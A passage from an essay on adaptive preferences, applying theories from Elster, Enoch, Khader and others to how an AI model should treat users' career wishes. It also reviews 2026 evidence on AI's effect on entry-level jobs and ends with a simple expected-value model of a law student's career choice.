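The law student doesn't resemble the fox, since she hasn't dismissed something she couldn't have. But if she had once wanted to be a violinist, and began to find music frivolous after every conservatoire turned her down, her low opinion of music would be sour grapes and her ambition in law might owe something to it. Sen and Nussbaum would have little to say about her, because she is not deprived and she wants a great deal. On Khader's definition, ten years of late nights could plausibly count as inconsistent with basic flourishing only if they wrecked her health, and many lawyers would say they traded sleep for work they loved. She also formed the wish at a law school, which is not a bad setting for basic flourishing.

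The manager is even less like the fox, because he wants a post he will probably not get. A well-known study of American soldiers in the 1940s found that men were more frustrated about promotion in the services where it was easier to get. The usual explanation is that good odds gave them excessive hopes. Elster's alternative is that men who saw a fair chance of promotion stopped telling themselves they didn't want it. On either explanation, we would expect ambition like the manager's in a company that promotes people fairly often. Nussbaum worries instead about the attitude of Jayamma, who had no chance of promotion and never asked for one.

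The translator knows she could use machine drafts and turns them down, so she easily passes Elster's freedom test. She is not deprived either, although falling rates may eventually make her poor. If they do, drafting by hand could become inconsistent with her basic flourishing, but her preference for it would still not meet the rest of Khader's definition, because she learned her trade and came to love it in decent conditions.

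### Is the wish to have a job adaptive?

All three chose among careers, but none ever had the option of living comfortably without one. Their wish to work at all is therefore a better candidate for an adaptive preference than their particular ambitions, and Cholbi argues that it is one. Besides a lack of options, he requires that people formed the preference in unjust conditions and that they find the alternatives unthinkable, in the sense that they know other people live that way but can't see it as a life for themselves.

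Cholbi thinks the wish to work meets both requirements. Many jobs pay too little to lift people out of poverty, employers monitor their staff and restrict what they may say, and nearly everyone has to work to live decently. Politicians on the left and the right treat creating jobs as the main purpose of economic policy, and people who refuse to work look like deviants. Cholbi adds that people rate work as a whole much more highly than its parts, which he takes as a sign that injustice produced the wish and didn't just coincide with it. In a 2008 survey, 51% of American workers were satisfied with their jobs overall, but on each of six aspects, including hours, income and pensions, fewer than half were "very satisfied".

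That evidence is weak. Someone can be satisfied with a job but not *very* satisfied with its pension, so the two figures don't conflict. The six aspects also leave out purpose and the company of others, which many people say they want to work for. Cholbi himself cites a survey in which four in five American workers found their work meaningful in some way, which could explain why they like it overall despite the hours. It also isn't irrational to want work in general but dislike the job one has.

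His claim about injustice is stronger, but it covers only some workers. He grants that well-paid, skilled or unionised people often get a fair return for their effort, which excludes the manager and probably the student and the translator. His argument applies far better to a warehouse worker who can't afford to leave a degrading job and has come to think that a decent person puts up with it. Her case would also interest Sen and Nussbaum.

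### When the constraint lifts

In the standard examples, people want too little because they have adapted to a constraint that is still there. The fox still can't reach the grapes, and the kiln where Jayamma worked still didn't promote women. The worry about AI and work is nearly the reverse. The constraint is lifting, or may lift, and people go on wanting what it used to make necessary. Suppose AI makes a country rich enough to pay everyone a comfortable income, and the student still wants to be a partner. She now has more options than before and, if anything, has adapted too little to them.

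Elster's reversibility test says that an adaptive preference should change when the person's situation does. If someone still wants to work once they could live well without it, their wish probably wasn't adaptive in his sense. Lottery winners who keep working have faced a version of this test, but most people haven't, because they still need their wages.

AI might also shrink her options. If firms stop hiring junior lawyers, partnership could move out of reach while she still wants it. Elster treats this as a good sign too. When people want many things they aren't free to do, he takes it as evidence that they don't in general adjust their wants to fit their options. The student may be unrealistic and may face years of disappointment, but she isn't persuading herself that partnership is undesirable because she can't have it.

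The freedom test is less convincing when the constraint has only recently gone. Elster says that if someone knows she could do otherwise, necessity can't have shaped her want. But people can learn to want something while they have no choice and go on wanting it once they have one. The translator is free to use a machine draft, so necessity isn't keeping her preference in place today, but it may have helped create that preference thirty years ago, when everyone drafted by hand. Elster seems to recognize this problem. He ends the essay by arguing that nobody can judge a preference without knowing its history, and cites Aristotle, who thought that whether a person is to blame for an act may depend on whether he had a choice earlier.

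Elster does think people are better off without one kind of wish for the unavailable, which he calls counteradaptive. People with such wishes want things *because* they can't have them, like someone who longs for London while living in Paris and for Paris once he has moved to London. The translator's wish would be counteradaptive if she began to insist on drafting by hand only when machines made it rare, and would lose interest if everyone took it up again. This is unlikely to be true of a woman who has drafted by hand for thirty years, but it may be true of a few of the people who take up old crafts after AI has made them unnecessary.

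### People who say they never wanted a career

Suppose a bookkeeper loses her job to AI and can't find another. Six months later she tells an assistant that she never really wanted a career and asks for help planning a quiet life on a small income. She has lost an option and now thinks little of it, almost exactly as in Elster's fable.

Her change of mind may still not be sour grapes. Six months at home may have taught her that she had been miserable at work, or she may have seen that bookkeeping had no future and trained herself, as a Stoic would, to want other things. Breakey defends a response between sour grapes and this kind of self-training, which he calls Hellenistic adaptation, after the Greek schools that recommended it. A person drops a desire because she has little chance of satisfying it and holding on to it makes her unhappy. She needn't follow a programme of self-discipline,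 and Breakey mentions people who burn old photographs or just tell themselves to grow up. He thinks most such changes involve enough awareness to count as autonomous. If he is right, Elster draws the line between adaptation and character planning too sharply.

The reversibility test would help here. If a firm offered the bookkeeper her old post and she accepted at once, admitting that she had missed it, her indifference was adaptive. If she turned it down, she had probably learned something or really changed. If nobody makes the offer, one might have to rely on Elster's other signs. If she talked mainly about how hollow careers are, that would be a little suspicious. It would be more reassuring if she talked about her choir and her grandchildren. Her word "never" is also a claim about the past. If she spent ten years studying at night for accountancy exams, that claim is probably false, even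 if she truly doesn't want a career now.

Sen, Nussbaum and Khader would look at how she lives. If her income covers a decent life, they have no reason to call her new preference adaptive, whatever mental process produced it. If she is going without heating or medicine and says she needs nothing more, she closely resembles the man in Sen's lecture.

Under Elster's theory, an assistant has more reason to question the bookkeeper's contentment than the student's ambition, even though the ambition was formed in the old economy. The theory therefore does not support the assumption that AI makes old wishes suspect and leaves new ones sound.

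The definitions sort these wishes as follows:

| Wish | Elster | Sen and Nussbaum | Khader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's wish for partnership | No, unless it grew out of giving up something she couldn't have | No | Very unlikely |
| The manager's wish for promotion | No, though losing interest after a refusal could be | No | No |
| The translator's wish to draft by hand | No, unless its history shows otherwise | No | No, even if it makes her poor |
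| A warehouse worker's acceptance of a degrading job | Only if she unconsciously stopped wanting better | Yes | Yes, if the job harms her basic flourishing |
| The bookkeeper's loss of interest in a career | Yes, if she would want the job back once she could have it | Only if she is deprived | Only if it harms her basic flourishing and she formed it in hardship |

A critic of the student's ambition could define adaptive preferences more broadly, to include any wish that scarcity first made necessary. That definition would cover the student and perhaps the translator, but also the man who still enjoys the vegetable garden he started when food was scarce.

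## Does a preference lose its authority because of how it was formed?

The gardener's hobby seems no worse for having begun in scarcity, but some philosophers think that certain origins do count against a preference. They usually appeal to autonomy, which means governing one's life by motives that are one's own, and argue that a preference with the wrong history isn't fully one's own. Others think the history doesn't matter as long as the person stands by the preference now.

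The translator learned to draft by hand when everyone did, so her history so far doesn't show the disagreement. Suppose that as a young woman she also wanted to be a conference interpreter, but her agency sent only men to conferences. She kept translating documents, and within a few years she had decided that interpreting was glib and that slow, careful drafting was the real craft. Thirty years later she loves the work and wants the assistant to leave her first drafts alone.

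### Hidden causes and unwelcome histories

Ben Colburn objects to preferences formed by covert influences, which work only while the person doesn't notice them. If the fox told himself that he calls the grapes sour because he can't reach them, he would struggle to keep thinking they were sour. Colburn thinks adaptive preferences in general depend on such concealment. On his view, the translator's preference would be defective if it would disappear once the translator thought, "I look down on interpreting because they wouldn't let me do it."

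Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn hasn't shown anything wrong with such preferences. He considers someone who learns what really made her like ice cream and still likes it. The cause of her liking is different from her reason for eating ice cream, which is presumably that it tastes good. He also distinguishes what first produced a preference from what makes a person keep it, which matters a good deal for a wish that is thirty years old. The translator may have started out of wounded pride, but if she keeps drafting because she enjoys getting a sentence right, she can admit to what sustains her preference today.

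John Christman tests a preference by how the person would react to its history if she knew it. In the early 1990s, he required that she would endorse the preference after reflecting on what caused it. He later required only that she wouldn't feel alienated from it, because he thought it too demanding to expect people to approve actively of everything they want. Two women with the same past can therefore get different results. The translator's wish would fail if she looked back and felt that her career was a consolation prize someone else had picked for her, but it would pass if she was angry at the agency and still glad to have ended up where she did.

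Oppression can shape people so thoroughly that they feel no alienation. This is the difficulty for Christman, who accepts that they may still be autonomous.

### Enoch's test of injustice

Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, finds that conclusion hard to believe. In his version of the woman who goes hungry for her husband's sake, she lives in a strongly patriarchal community and wholeheartedly approves of what she does. Enoch thinks her approval shows how deep the oppression goes. He therefore proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if injustice helped cause it, even if the person endorses it. The fox's indifference to the grapes passes this test, because nobody wronged him by growing them out of reach. It would fail if Aesop had caused it by stealing grapes that belonged to the fox.

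Enoch limits the test in several ways. The injustice must normally be against the person who holds the preference. It must also shape the preference in the right way. In his example, a kidnapping victim spends years locked in a room with little but a piano, learns to love playing, and still loves it after being freed. The kidnapping was unjust and caused the love of the piano, but the injustice had nothing to do with the music, so the preference is as autonomous as any other. Autonomy also comes in degrees, depending on how serious the injustice was and how much it contributed to the preference. People can also make a preference their own later. Enoch doesn't settle what this takes, but suggests that someone might have to understand the injustice and then endorse the preference.

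The translator's preference for drafting seems somewhat less than autonomous by this test, unless she has since made it her own. Her agency wronged her by sending only men, and she came to prefer drafting in response.

Less follows from this than one might expect, because Enoch separates two kinds of autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over one's own life, and nonalienation is living by commitments that are really one's own. If injustice shaped a preference, that damages only nonalienation, so overriding the translator would still violate her sovereignty. Enoch also says that a lack of autonomy is never itself a reason to interfere. It weakens one of the usual reasons against interfering but leaves the others, such as the fact that interventions often fail.

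Enoch's remarks about helping people apply more directly to assistants, because people mostly ask assistants for help, not to be left alone. We often ought to help a friend with a slightly ill-conceived project because it is his life, and Enoch thinks this reason weakens when injustice against the friend shaped the project. An assistant might therefore have somewhat less reason to help the translator than to help a colleague with a happier past. But respect for autonomy is only one reason to mark the errors in her draft. She also asked for help, the work is useful to her, and it harms nobody.

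### Was the old economy unjust or only different?

The argument for deferring less to people's preferences about work relies on the fact that AI is removing the conditions that formed them. On Enoch's account, those preferences lose authority only if the conditions were also unjust. Nobody wronged the translator by failing to invent a good translation machine before she started work, and the scarcity of skilled labour was no more unjust than the grapes growing too high.

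Enoch does find fault with some preferences that people form in response to bad luck. He describes a teenager who wants above all to compose great music, finds that she lacks the talent, and comes to prefer philosophy. If she changed her mind because wanting to compose hurt, and not because she discovered anything good about philosophy, she did so for the wrong kind of reason. He compares this to believing that the number of stars is even because someone offered you money to believe it. He thinks this makes her preference somewhat irrational, but no less hers.

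Tying income to a job is easier to call unjust than scarcity is. Cholbi argues that it is unjust, though his argument fits a badly paid warehouse worker better than a lawyer. A more radical critic might say that any society rich enough to support everyone wrongs all its members by making them work for a living. On that view, almost every career preference in a rich country would be less than fully autonomous. Enoch foresees this result for broad theories of injustice and accepts it, calling it a worry about politics and not about his theory.

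An assistant that adopted the radical view would be taking sides in a dispute that voters have not settled. It would also have to distrust both ambition and the wish to stop working. The manager's brother, who wants to retire at fifty and never see an office again, formed that wish in the same labour market, quite possibly in reaction to the worst parts of it.

Even if the wage system is unjust, many preferences formed under it keep their authority for the same reason as in the piano case. The law student may have gone to law school because she needed a salary and found there that she loved arguing about statutes. That love has as little to do with her need for a salary as the music had to do with the kidnapping. The warehouse worker's belief that a decent person puts up with degrading work is different because it is a response to the degrading treatment itself.

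In *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, Pettigrew (2024) doubts that injustice is the right test. He describes a self-reliant gay man in a severely homophobic society who can't overcome the hostility alone. The man joins a group of activists, grudgingly at first, but over time comes to value acting together so much that he would choose it even if he could now succeed by himself. Oppression caused his preference, but it seems wrong to say that the preference isn't his. Many trade unionists could tell a similar story about a bad employer. Enoch could reasonably reply that the man has made the preference his own, but that reply depends on what happened after the preference was formed.

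Pettigrew also suspects that the test is circular. A society might offer women caring roles and men self-interested ones, and bring up each sex to want the roles on offer. Everyone would then get what they want. Whether the society is unjust depends partly on whether those wants should count, but on Enoch's account that depends on whether the society is unjust. The same problem arises if a labour market leads people to want the careers it offers.

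In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Pettigrew compares two people under unjust social pressure and concludes that the way a preference was formed matters. A patient agrees to a dangerous operation because her illness will stop her from working, and books, schools and parents have all taught her that only productive lives are worth anything. Holt never wanted children, gives in to pressure to have one, and comes to love being a parent. Pettigrew thinks the patient's consent is less than fully effective, but that Holt could validly agree to a second child. Raising the first made Holt attend closely to what parenthood is like, which left room for Holt to judge it, whereas the patient never encountered another way of thinking about a life without work.

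This fits the translator better than a single judgment about her whole history. She has paid close attention to sentences for thirty years, so her love of drafting is well founded even though discrimination kept her at the desk. Her low opinion of interpreting lacks that support because she has hardly done any interpreting.

### Standing by a wish now

In a 1971 article, Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. If he smokes, he acts on a desire he disowns. On Frankfurt's account, a desire is a person's own if her higher-order desires support it, however she acquired it. The translator's preference easily meets this test if she wants to be someone who drafts by hand. The manager's might not, because people who crave promotion sometimes wish they could stop caring about it.

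Gerald Dworkin also considered whether people identify with their desires, but he came to require that their reflection on those desires be free of manipulation and similar influences. His later theory therefore also depends partly on history.

Donald Bruckner, who answered Colburn, applied endorsement to adaptive preferences. As Breakey reports his test, such a preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. She needn't have acquired it autonomously, as long as she could retain it autonomously. Bruckner later added that she should consider how the preference arose as well as what it is for, which brings his view close to Christman's. It is still unclear how much reflection to require. People can endorse muddled preferences after a moment's thought, but almost nobody could meet a standard that demanded full information about every alternative.

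The law student's case shows why some people may not think endorsement is enough. Raskoff describes people who become lawyers because it is the path of least resistance. Some never settle on the career and feel estranged from it, while others drift into law and come to prefer it because it is where they ended up. She thinks both live less autonomously than someone who made a real commitment to law. Frankfurt would accept the contented drifter's preference. Bruckner would also accept it, provided the drifter could look back at how she came to prefer law and still endorse the result.

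Harriet Baber defends preferences differently, arguing that the deprived people in the standard examples mostly don't prefer their conditions. They are making the best of poor options and would take better ones if they had them and knew about them. If they do acquire a taste for something others think bad, they are usually still better off when they get it. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017), she answers Khader's complaint that preference-based theories would oblige us to satisfy "deformed" wants. She thinks the complaint rests on a questionable idea of what a preference is.

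On this view, the warehouse worker who asks for help keeping her job has told the assistant that she prefers it to unemployment, but not that she prefers it to a good job. Enoch agrees about such cases. A preference for the least bad option isn't adaptive in his sense, and choosing that option doesn't mean that the person consented to having only bad ones. Taking it away would make the person's situation even worse.

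Dale Dorsey goes further and argues that if something is wrong with the preferences in the usual examples, it can't be that they are adaptive. A critic would have to find another fault, such as the harm a preference does, and could then drop the word "adaptive".

Breakey defends Hellenistic adaptation, which means dropping a desire one is unlikely to satisfy, partly because it makes people freer. The Stoic Epictetus warned that someone who wants only what other people can grant depends on them for her happiness. That warning applies to the manager, whose superiors decide whether he is promoted.

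Breakey also argues that a preference can deserve respect without being autonomous. In one example, Amy's parents hoped to make a fortune from her tennis and forced her to practise relentlessly as a child. As an adult, free of them, she loves the game and would feel its loss deeply. Stopping her from playing out of concern about her childhood would only harm her again.

But he thinks a woman's adapted preference, though a good reason for deciding what happens to her, is a poor guide to what opportunities other people should have. Begon makes a related distinction between preferences that are a poor guide to someone's interests and those that are a poor guide to what people are owed. So an assistant can follow the translator's wishes about her own drafts without hesitation. If she asked it to plan the training of the agency's young women and leave out interpreting, her experience would be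 a bad reason to leave it out.

### Where the verdicts split

If the translator learned to draft by hand only because everyone did, none of these philosophers has much to object to. Nobody wronged her, and the cause was never a secret. With the men-only conferences in her past, the verdicts differ:

| Account | What matters | The translator's wish |
|---|---|---|
| Colburn | Whether the wish depends on a hidden cause | Defective if it would collapse once she admitted why she turned against interpreting |
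| Christman | How she would feel about the history | Hers, unless the history alienates her from it |
| Enoch | Whether injustice against her shaped it | Less than fully hers, until she makes it her own |
| Pettigrew in the Blog of the APA | How the pressure produced it | Hers, because she came to love drafting by attending to it |
| Frankfurt | Whether she wants to have the desire | Hers |
| Bruckner | Whether she would endorse it after examining it and its history | Rational if she would |
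| Baber | Whether she is better off getting what she wants | Worth satisfying |
| Breakey | Whether it matters to her now | Worth respecting in her own work |

Even the stricter accounts leave the remedy largely to the person who holds the preference. If she looks honestly at what caused a wish and still has it, the wish is no longer covert. A person who knows about an injustice can also endorse how she has responded to it. An assistant can't do this examining or endorsing for her.

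### When is a cause a reason for doubt?

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream is no reason to reject the structure, because experiments support it.

Origins can still be relevant. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees may be right, but once you know it is stuck, its reading gives you no reason to think the temperature is 20 degrees. Similarly, if you learn that the cause of a belief would have produced it whether or not it was true, you haven't shown that the belief is false, but you need some other support for it.

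Whether this can happen to the translator's wish depends on what kind of wish it is. She may simply enjoy drafting by hand. Enoch remarks that an itch is a reason to scratch whatever its history, and on a simple view of preferences, a taste is much the same. Enjoyment isn't a belief that could turn out to be false, so facts about how she came to enjoy the work can't undermine it. She might no longer enjoy it as much as she says, but we would learn that from how she feels now.

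Or drafting by hand may be a plan for earning more, because her clients pay extra for it. Then it matters whether they still do. The plan's age is a good reason to check, but if the plan has failed, that's because the clients changed. A plan she made last week would also be a bad one if she based it on a bad tip.

She may also believe that a translator owes an author her own work on every sentence. This moral conviction could be mistaken. If her teachers and colleagues all repeated it, and all had incomes to protect, she might well have come to believe it even if it were false. Her confidence would then be weak evidence that it is true, and she would need reasons she can state, perhaps that readers trust the name on the title page. If she has such reasons, the assistant should judge them on their merits, regardless of how she came to hold the belief.

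Origins therefore matter most for convictions. In preferences about work, the clearest example is probably the belief that a person without a job is worthless, which Pettigrew's patient absorbed from everything around her. But someone who believes that careers are a relic and only leisure is real living should examine that belief too, especially if he picked it up from people who sell automation.

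Many career wishes mix all three. The law student may enjoy legal work, need the money and think that lawyers do some good. Her background could cast doubt on her belief about lawyers without casting doubt on her enjoyment of the work.

### Working it out with the person

Khader thinks outsiders who are worried by someone's preference should work with that person to decide what to do. Her book is about public institutions that try to help poor and oppressed women, and she thinks they should intervene when a woman's preferences damage her basic flourishing. As Ann Cudd describes the method in her review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the institution starts with only a vague idea of a good life, then discusses with the woman what a good life would be for her and what prevents it. If she is choosing sensibly among bad options, the institution should improve the options and leave her preferences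 alone.

Khader rejects the claim that these women lack autonomy. She argues that they usually want good things for themselves in most parts of life, so an outsider can build on what they already want. She also thinks that calling them nonautonomous blames their attitudes for a problem that lies in their deprivation. Cudd objects that this conflates two questions, since a woman's preference may be nonautonomous even if telling her so would be disrespectful or useless. Cudd's objection seems right, but it doesn't undermine Khader's practical advice. Even an outsider who accepts Enoch's theory would have to talk to the woman to find out whether injustice shaped her preference or only her options.

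Khader admits that her method has trouble with people who still don't want to flourish after all the discussion. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, raises a subtler worry. She distinguishes letting people live by their own convictions from recognising those convictions as worth something. Someone who starts from a list of human goods can leave a person free to reject one of them but still dismiss her reasons for rejecting it. Terlazzo directs this mainly at Nussbaum but thinks it applies to Khader too. An assistant could fail the translator in the same way if it checked her drafts faithfully but dismissed her as a victim of a sexist agency.

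Khader's case for intervening doesn't apply to the translator, who isn't deprived, but the case for asking still does, because an assistant typically knows even less about a user than an aid worker knows about a village. The assistant can't tell from a request to mark errors whether she drafts by hand for pleasure, for money or on principle, but she could explain in a sentence if asked.

### What an assistant can conclude from origin alone

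None of these theories lets us conclude that a wish counts for less just because it arose when skilled labour was scarce. On Colburn's account, we would need to know that the wish has a hidden cause, and on Enoch's, that someone wronged the person in a way that shaped it. On Christman's and Bruckner's accounts, we would need to know how the person would respond to the wish's history. We can't learn these facts from economic history, because they are about a particular person's life.

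Even if an assistant learns such a fact, it can't conclude that it may overrule her. On Enoch's view, which gives injustice the most weight, her wish loses some of its special claim to respect, but the decision remains hers.

But the way a preference formed can be a good reason to ask about it. If the translator mentions that her agency never sent women to conferences, the assistant might ask whether she would still like to try interpreting. If she says she would have loved it at twenty-five but would now rather stay at her desk, the assistant has learned much more about her wish than it could from how the wish formed, and it can go back to marking the errors.

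## What if the wish rests on an outdated belief about the labour market?

Many wishes about work depend partly on a forecast. The law student may want partnership because she loves arguing cases, because she thinks law is a secure career, or both. If AI is making law less secure, few people would object to an assistant telling her so, since hardly anyone wants to act on a mistaken belief. But nobody knows how secure law will be in 2040, and some of what people value in their work also depends on their beliefs about AI.

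### Telling the belief from the value

The student who says "I want to make partner" may not have noticed that she is making a prediction about the labour market. She can test how much her wish depends on it by asking whether she would still want to practise law if it were as insecure as acting. If she would rather do something else, she mainly wanted security, and news about the market should change her plan. If she would still choose law, the news should change only her expectations. Her answer may well be somewhere in between, if she would accept a few lean years but not a whole career of them.

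She can also be wrong about the job itself. Many partners at large law firms advise on mergers and rarely see a judge, but she may want to become a partner because she expects to argue cases in court. She could make that mistake with or without AI. If she learned what those partners do, she would still want to argue cases but would probably choose a different firm.

The manager's wish has the same structure. He may want the director's post because he wants to lead people and believes the post would let him. If his company plans to merge departments and leave the director with a budget but no team, he has a good reason to look elsewhere, and nobody has to persuade him that he cares too much about rank.

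### What would she want if she knew everything?

Some philosophers and economists base their theory of wellbeing on informed preferences, the ones a person would have if she were rational and knew the facts. The economist John Harsanyi argued that we should use these preferences, rather than people's actual ones, to decide what people ought to do for one another. If the student wants partnership only because she has the wrong salary figures, getting it may do her no good.

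Ng replies in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* that Harsanyi's argument, taken to its conclusion, supports judging a person's welfare by happiness rather than by informed preferences. The reasoning is roughly that we discount a mistaken preference because satisfying it would leave the person worse off, so we are already judging her life by something other than her preferences. A defender of Harsanyi can answer that the student might knowingly choose a hard career that makes her less happy, and that this could still be the better life for her.

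The theory must also specify whose wants count. A version of the student who knew everything about music might want to hear string quartets that would bore the actual student. Peter Railton therefore asked, in 1986, what the fully informed person would want her actual, less informed self to want. The informed self acts as an adviser and doesn't impose her own tastes.

David Sobel doubted in 1994 that such an adviser is possible. To compare careers properly, she would have to know what each is like from the inside, and some lives feel the way they do only to people who haven't lived the others. For example, she can't know what it is like to be a judge who has never wanted to be anything but a lawyer while she also remembers loving life as a surgeon. She might live each life in turn and forget it before starting the next, but she would eventually have to remember them all at once to compare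 them, and the same problem would return.

Connie Rosati raised a different worry the following year. Someone who could absorb and vividly imagine every possible life would need a mind and temperament very unlike the student's, so it isn't clear why the student should care what this other person recommends. If the student is timid and experience has rid the adviser of every fear, the advice to become a war-crimes prosecutor may be of little use.

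These objections apply to the demand for *full* information, but not to a more modest idea. The student can benefit from learning that her salary figures are ten years old without knowing every possible life. An assistant can find and check the few beliefs her plan depends on, then let her decide as the person she is.

### Is AI removing the old conditions?

People who believe law is a secure career expect that firms will hire beginners and that those hired will earn well. Recent evidence on beginners across occupations is worrying but disputed.

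*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to track the employment of Americans aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in occupations highly exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do many of the tasks, and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. The exposed occupations now employ 19% fewer young workers than they would if they had kept pace with the others. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employers seem to have hired fewer beginners rather than dismissed the ones they had.

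The same researchers found that young people lost ground mainly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures. Employment grew among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and from mentors. A new law graduate knows statutes and cases but has yet to learn what a partner knows, such as when a client ought to settle. If the pattern holds in law, the student's difficulty will be getting into the profession and staying long enough to learn this.

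Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, a dissenting study from 2026, argues that the trouble started earlier. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from a Stanford economics institute, points to the sharp rise in American interest rates from March 2022. It adds that once Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for such influences, the decline among beginners becomes notable only in 2024, when AI was already good enough to be a plausible cause.

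Remote work is another possible cause of the fall in entry-level employment, because it makes beginners harder to train. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes Lambert and Schindler's study of four countries, in which remote work explained the fall better than AI did. But the jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs AI can help with (the correlation in that study was 0.7), so separating their effects is difficult. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after controlling for remote work.

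The most direct challenge comes from *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026). Fairlie and Wu reasoned that if AI was shutting graduates out of work, the effect should appear in the summer of 2026, when a new class was looking for jobs and employers were using AI widely. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers. It also didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees, even when Fairlie and Wu included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. This doesn't strictly contradict the payroll findings, because a graduate who can't find programming work and takes a hotel job is missing from the exposed occupations but isn't unemployed.

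Job advertisements fit the idea that it has become harder to start a career. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed for May 2026, when American entry-level postings were down 7.5% from a year earlier and senior postings were up 14.7%. People with over ten years' experience sent 30% of the applications for entry-level jobs. But according to the same paper, the European Central Bank and the OECD blame most of young people's difficulties on a cooling economy and a long-standing mismatch of skills.

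For workers as a whole, jobs have not become scarce. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year before (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). Part of that fall reflects a shrinking labour force, which lost a million people over the year (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). White-collar work has done worse than the rest. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its growth between 2005 and 2019. The researchers say employers never hired the missing workers, and that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the gap.

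### Pay and labour's share

The evidence on pay conflicts too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment adjusted more than base pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found the opposite, a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. They work for the investment firm Apollo and measured exposure by how people use Claude. The studies cover different groups, which may explain some of the disagreement. For example, a fall in hiring among 22-year-olds can disappear in an average over all ages. In Edlich and Slok's data, the lowest-paid quarter of workers lost the most, and there was no significant effect on top earners. That is mildly reassuring about a partner's income, though the data end in 2025.

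Across the American economy, hourly pay rose by 3.0% in the year to November 2026 while prices rose by about 3.7%, so an hour's work bought roughly 0.7% less than before. If an hour of work buys less while producing more, labour's share of income, the part that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, tends to fall. However, hourly earnings leave out benefits such as employers' health insurance costs, which count as compensation and which an economist quoted by Carbonaro says rose by 6.4%. Labour's share in the United States had also been falling slowly since about 2000, long before language models, so a further decline wouldn't by itself show that AI was responsible.

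The change in the translator's market is clearer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research showing that demand for freelance work in skills such as writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. Her falling rates fit that drop in demand.

None of these figures is specific to law firms, but together they make it reasonable to tell the student that professional work has probably become harder to enter, that AI is one likely cause among several, and that established workers have so far mostly kept their jobs.

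### How the forecasts have fared

Forecasts of mass unemployment have a poor record. Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that radiologists are now in short supply, although AI has spread through medical imaging much as Hinton expected. Reading scans is only one of a radiologist's many tasks, and an ageing population needs more scans.

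More recently, Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, feared that the graduates of 2026 might face their highest unemployment in years, but Fairlie and Wu found no such spike. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. Unemployment is still far below that range, but his five years run until 2030.

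This record gives the student a reason to distrust anyone who concludes that a job will disappear just because AI can do the task, but much less reason to expect law to stay as it is. Most of the employment data come from years when AI systems were far weaker than they are now, and hiring can change quickly once employers trust a tool.

Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* also describes a lawyer, who has more time for strategy and judgment once AI takes over the routine review of documents. Whether the profession shrinks depends on how much more legal work clients buy. If AI halves the hours each case needs, firms will need as many lawyers as before only if clients bring twice as many cases. Even then, firms may need fewer beginners, because routine review has traditionally been beginners' work.

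### The student's calculation

Suppose the student is choosing between law and a career in public health. Measure each by its lifetime pay on an invented scale. Law pays 100 if the old market lasts, meaning that firms go on hiring and promoting young lawyers roughly as they do now, and 30 if it doesn't. Public health pays 60 either way. If *p* is the chance that the old market lasts, law pays more on average when

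$$100p + 30(1-p) > 60$$

which simplifies to 70*p* > 30, or *p* above about 43%.

Now suppose that practising law is worth something to her apart from the money. Call it *v*, in the same units. Law is then the better choice when

$$p > \frac{30 - v}{70}$$

If *v* is 15, the threshold falls to about 21%. If *v* is 30 or more, she should choose law however bad the market looks. If she would slightly dread the work, the threshold rises.

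An assistant can help the student assess *p* by collecting the evidence on hiring, explaining why the studies disagree, and giving a range. It should look up recent figures first, because a model trained on older text may repeat the student's outdated belief. The range should be wide, because no study can establish what law firms will do in the late 2030s, when she would come up for partnership.

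Suppose the assistant puts *p* between 30% and 60%. If the student cares only about pay, her threshold is 43%, which lies inside that range, so the evidence doesn't settle her choice. If practising law is worth 15 to her, the threshold is 21%, which is below the whole range, so she can choose law without waiting for a better forecast. The uncertainty about AI therefore matters much more to a student who cares only about pay than to one who also values practising law this much.

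Only the student, not a labour economist, can supply the 15. An assistant could help her find it by asking, "If both careers were perfectly safe and public health paid 60, how low would the pay in law have to go before you stopped preferring it?" If she says 45, then *v* is 15, though her first answer may be a poor one.

The result is sensitive to how she fills in the details:

| What the student assumes | Law is better if the chance of the old market lasting exceeds |
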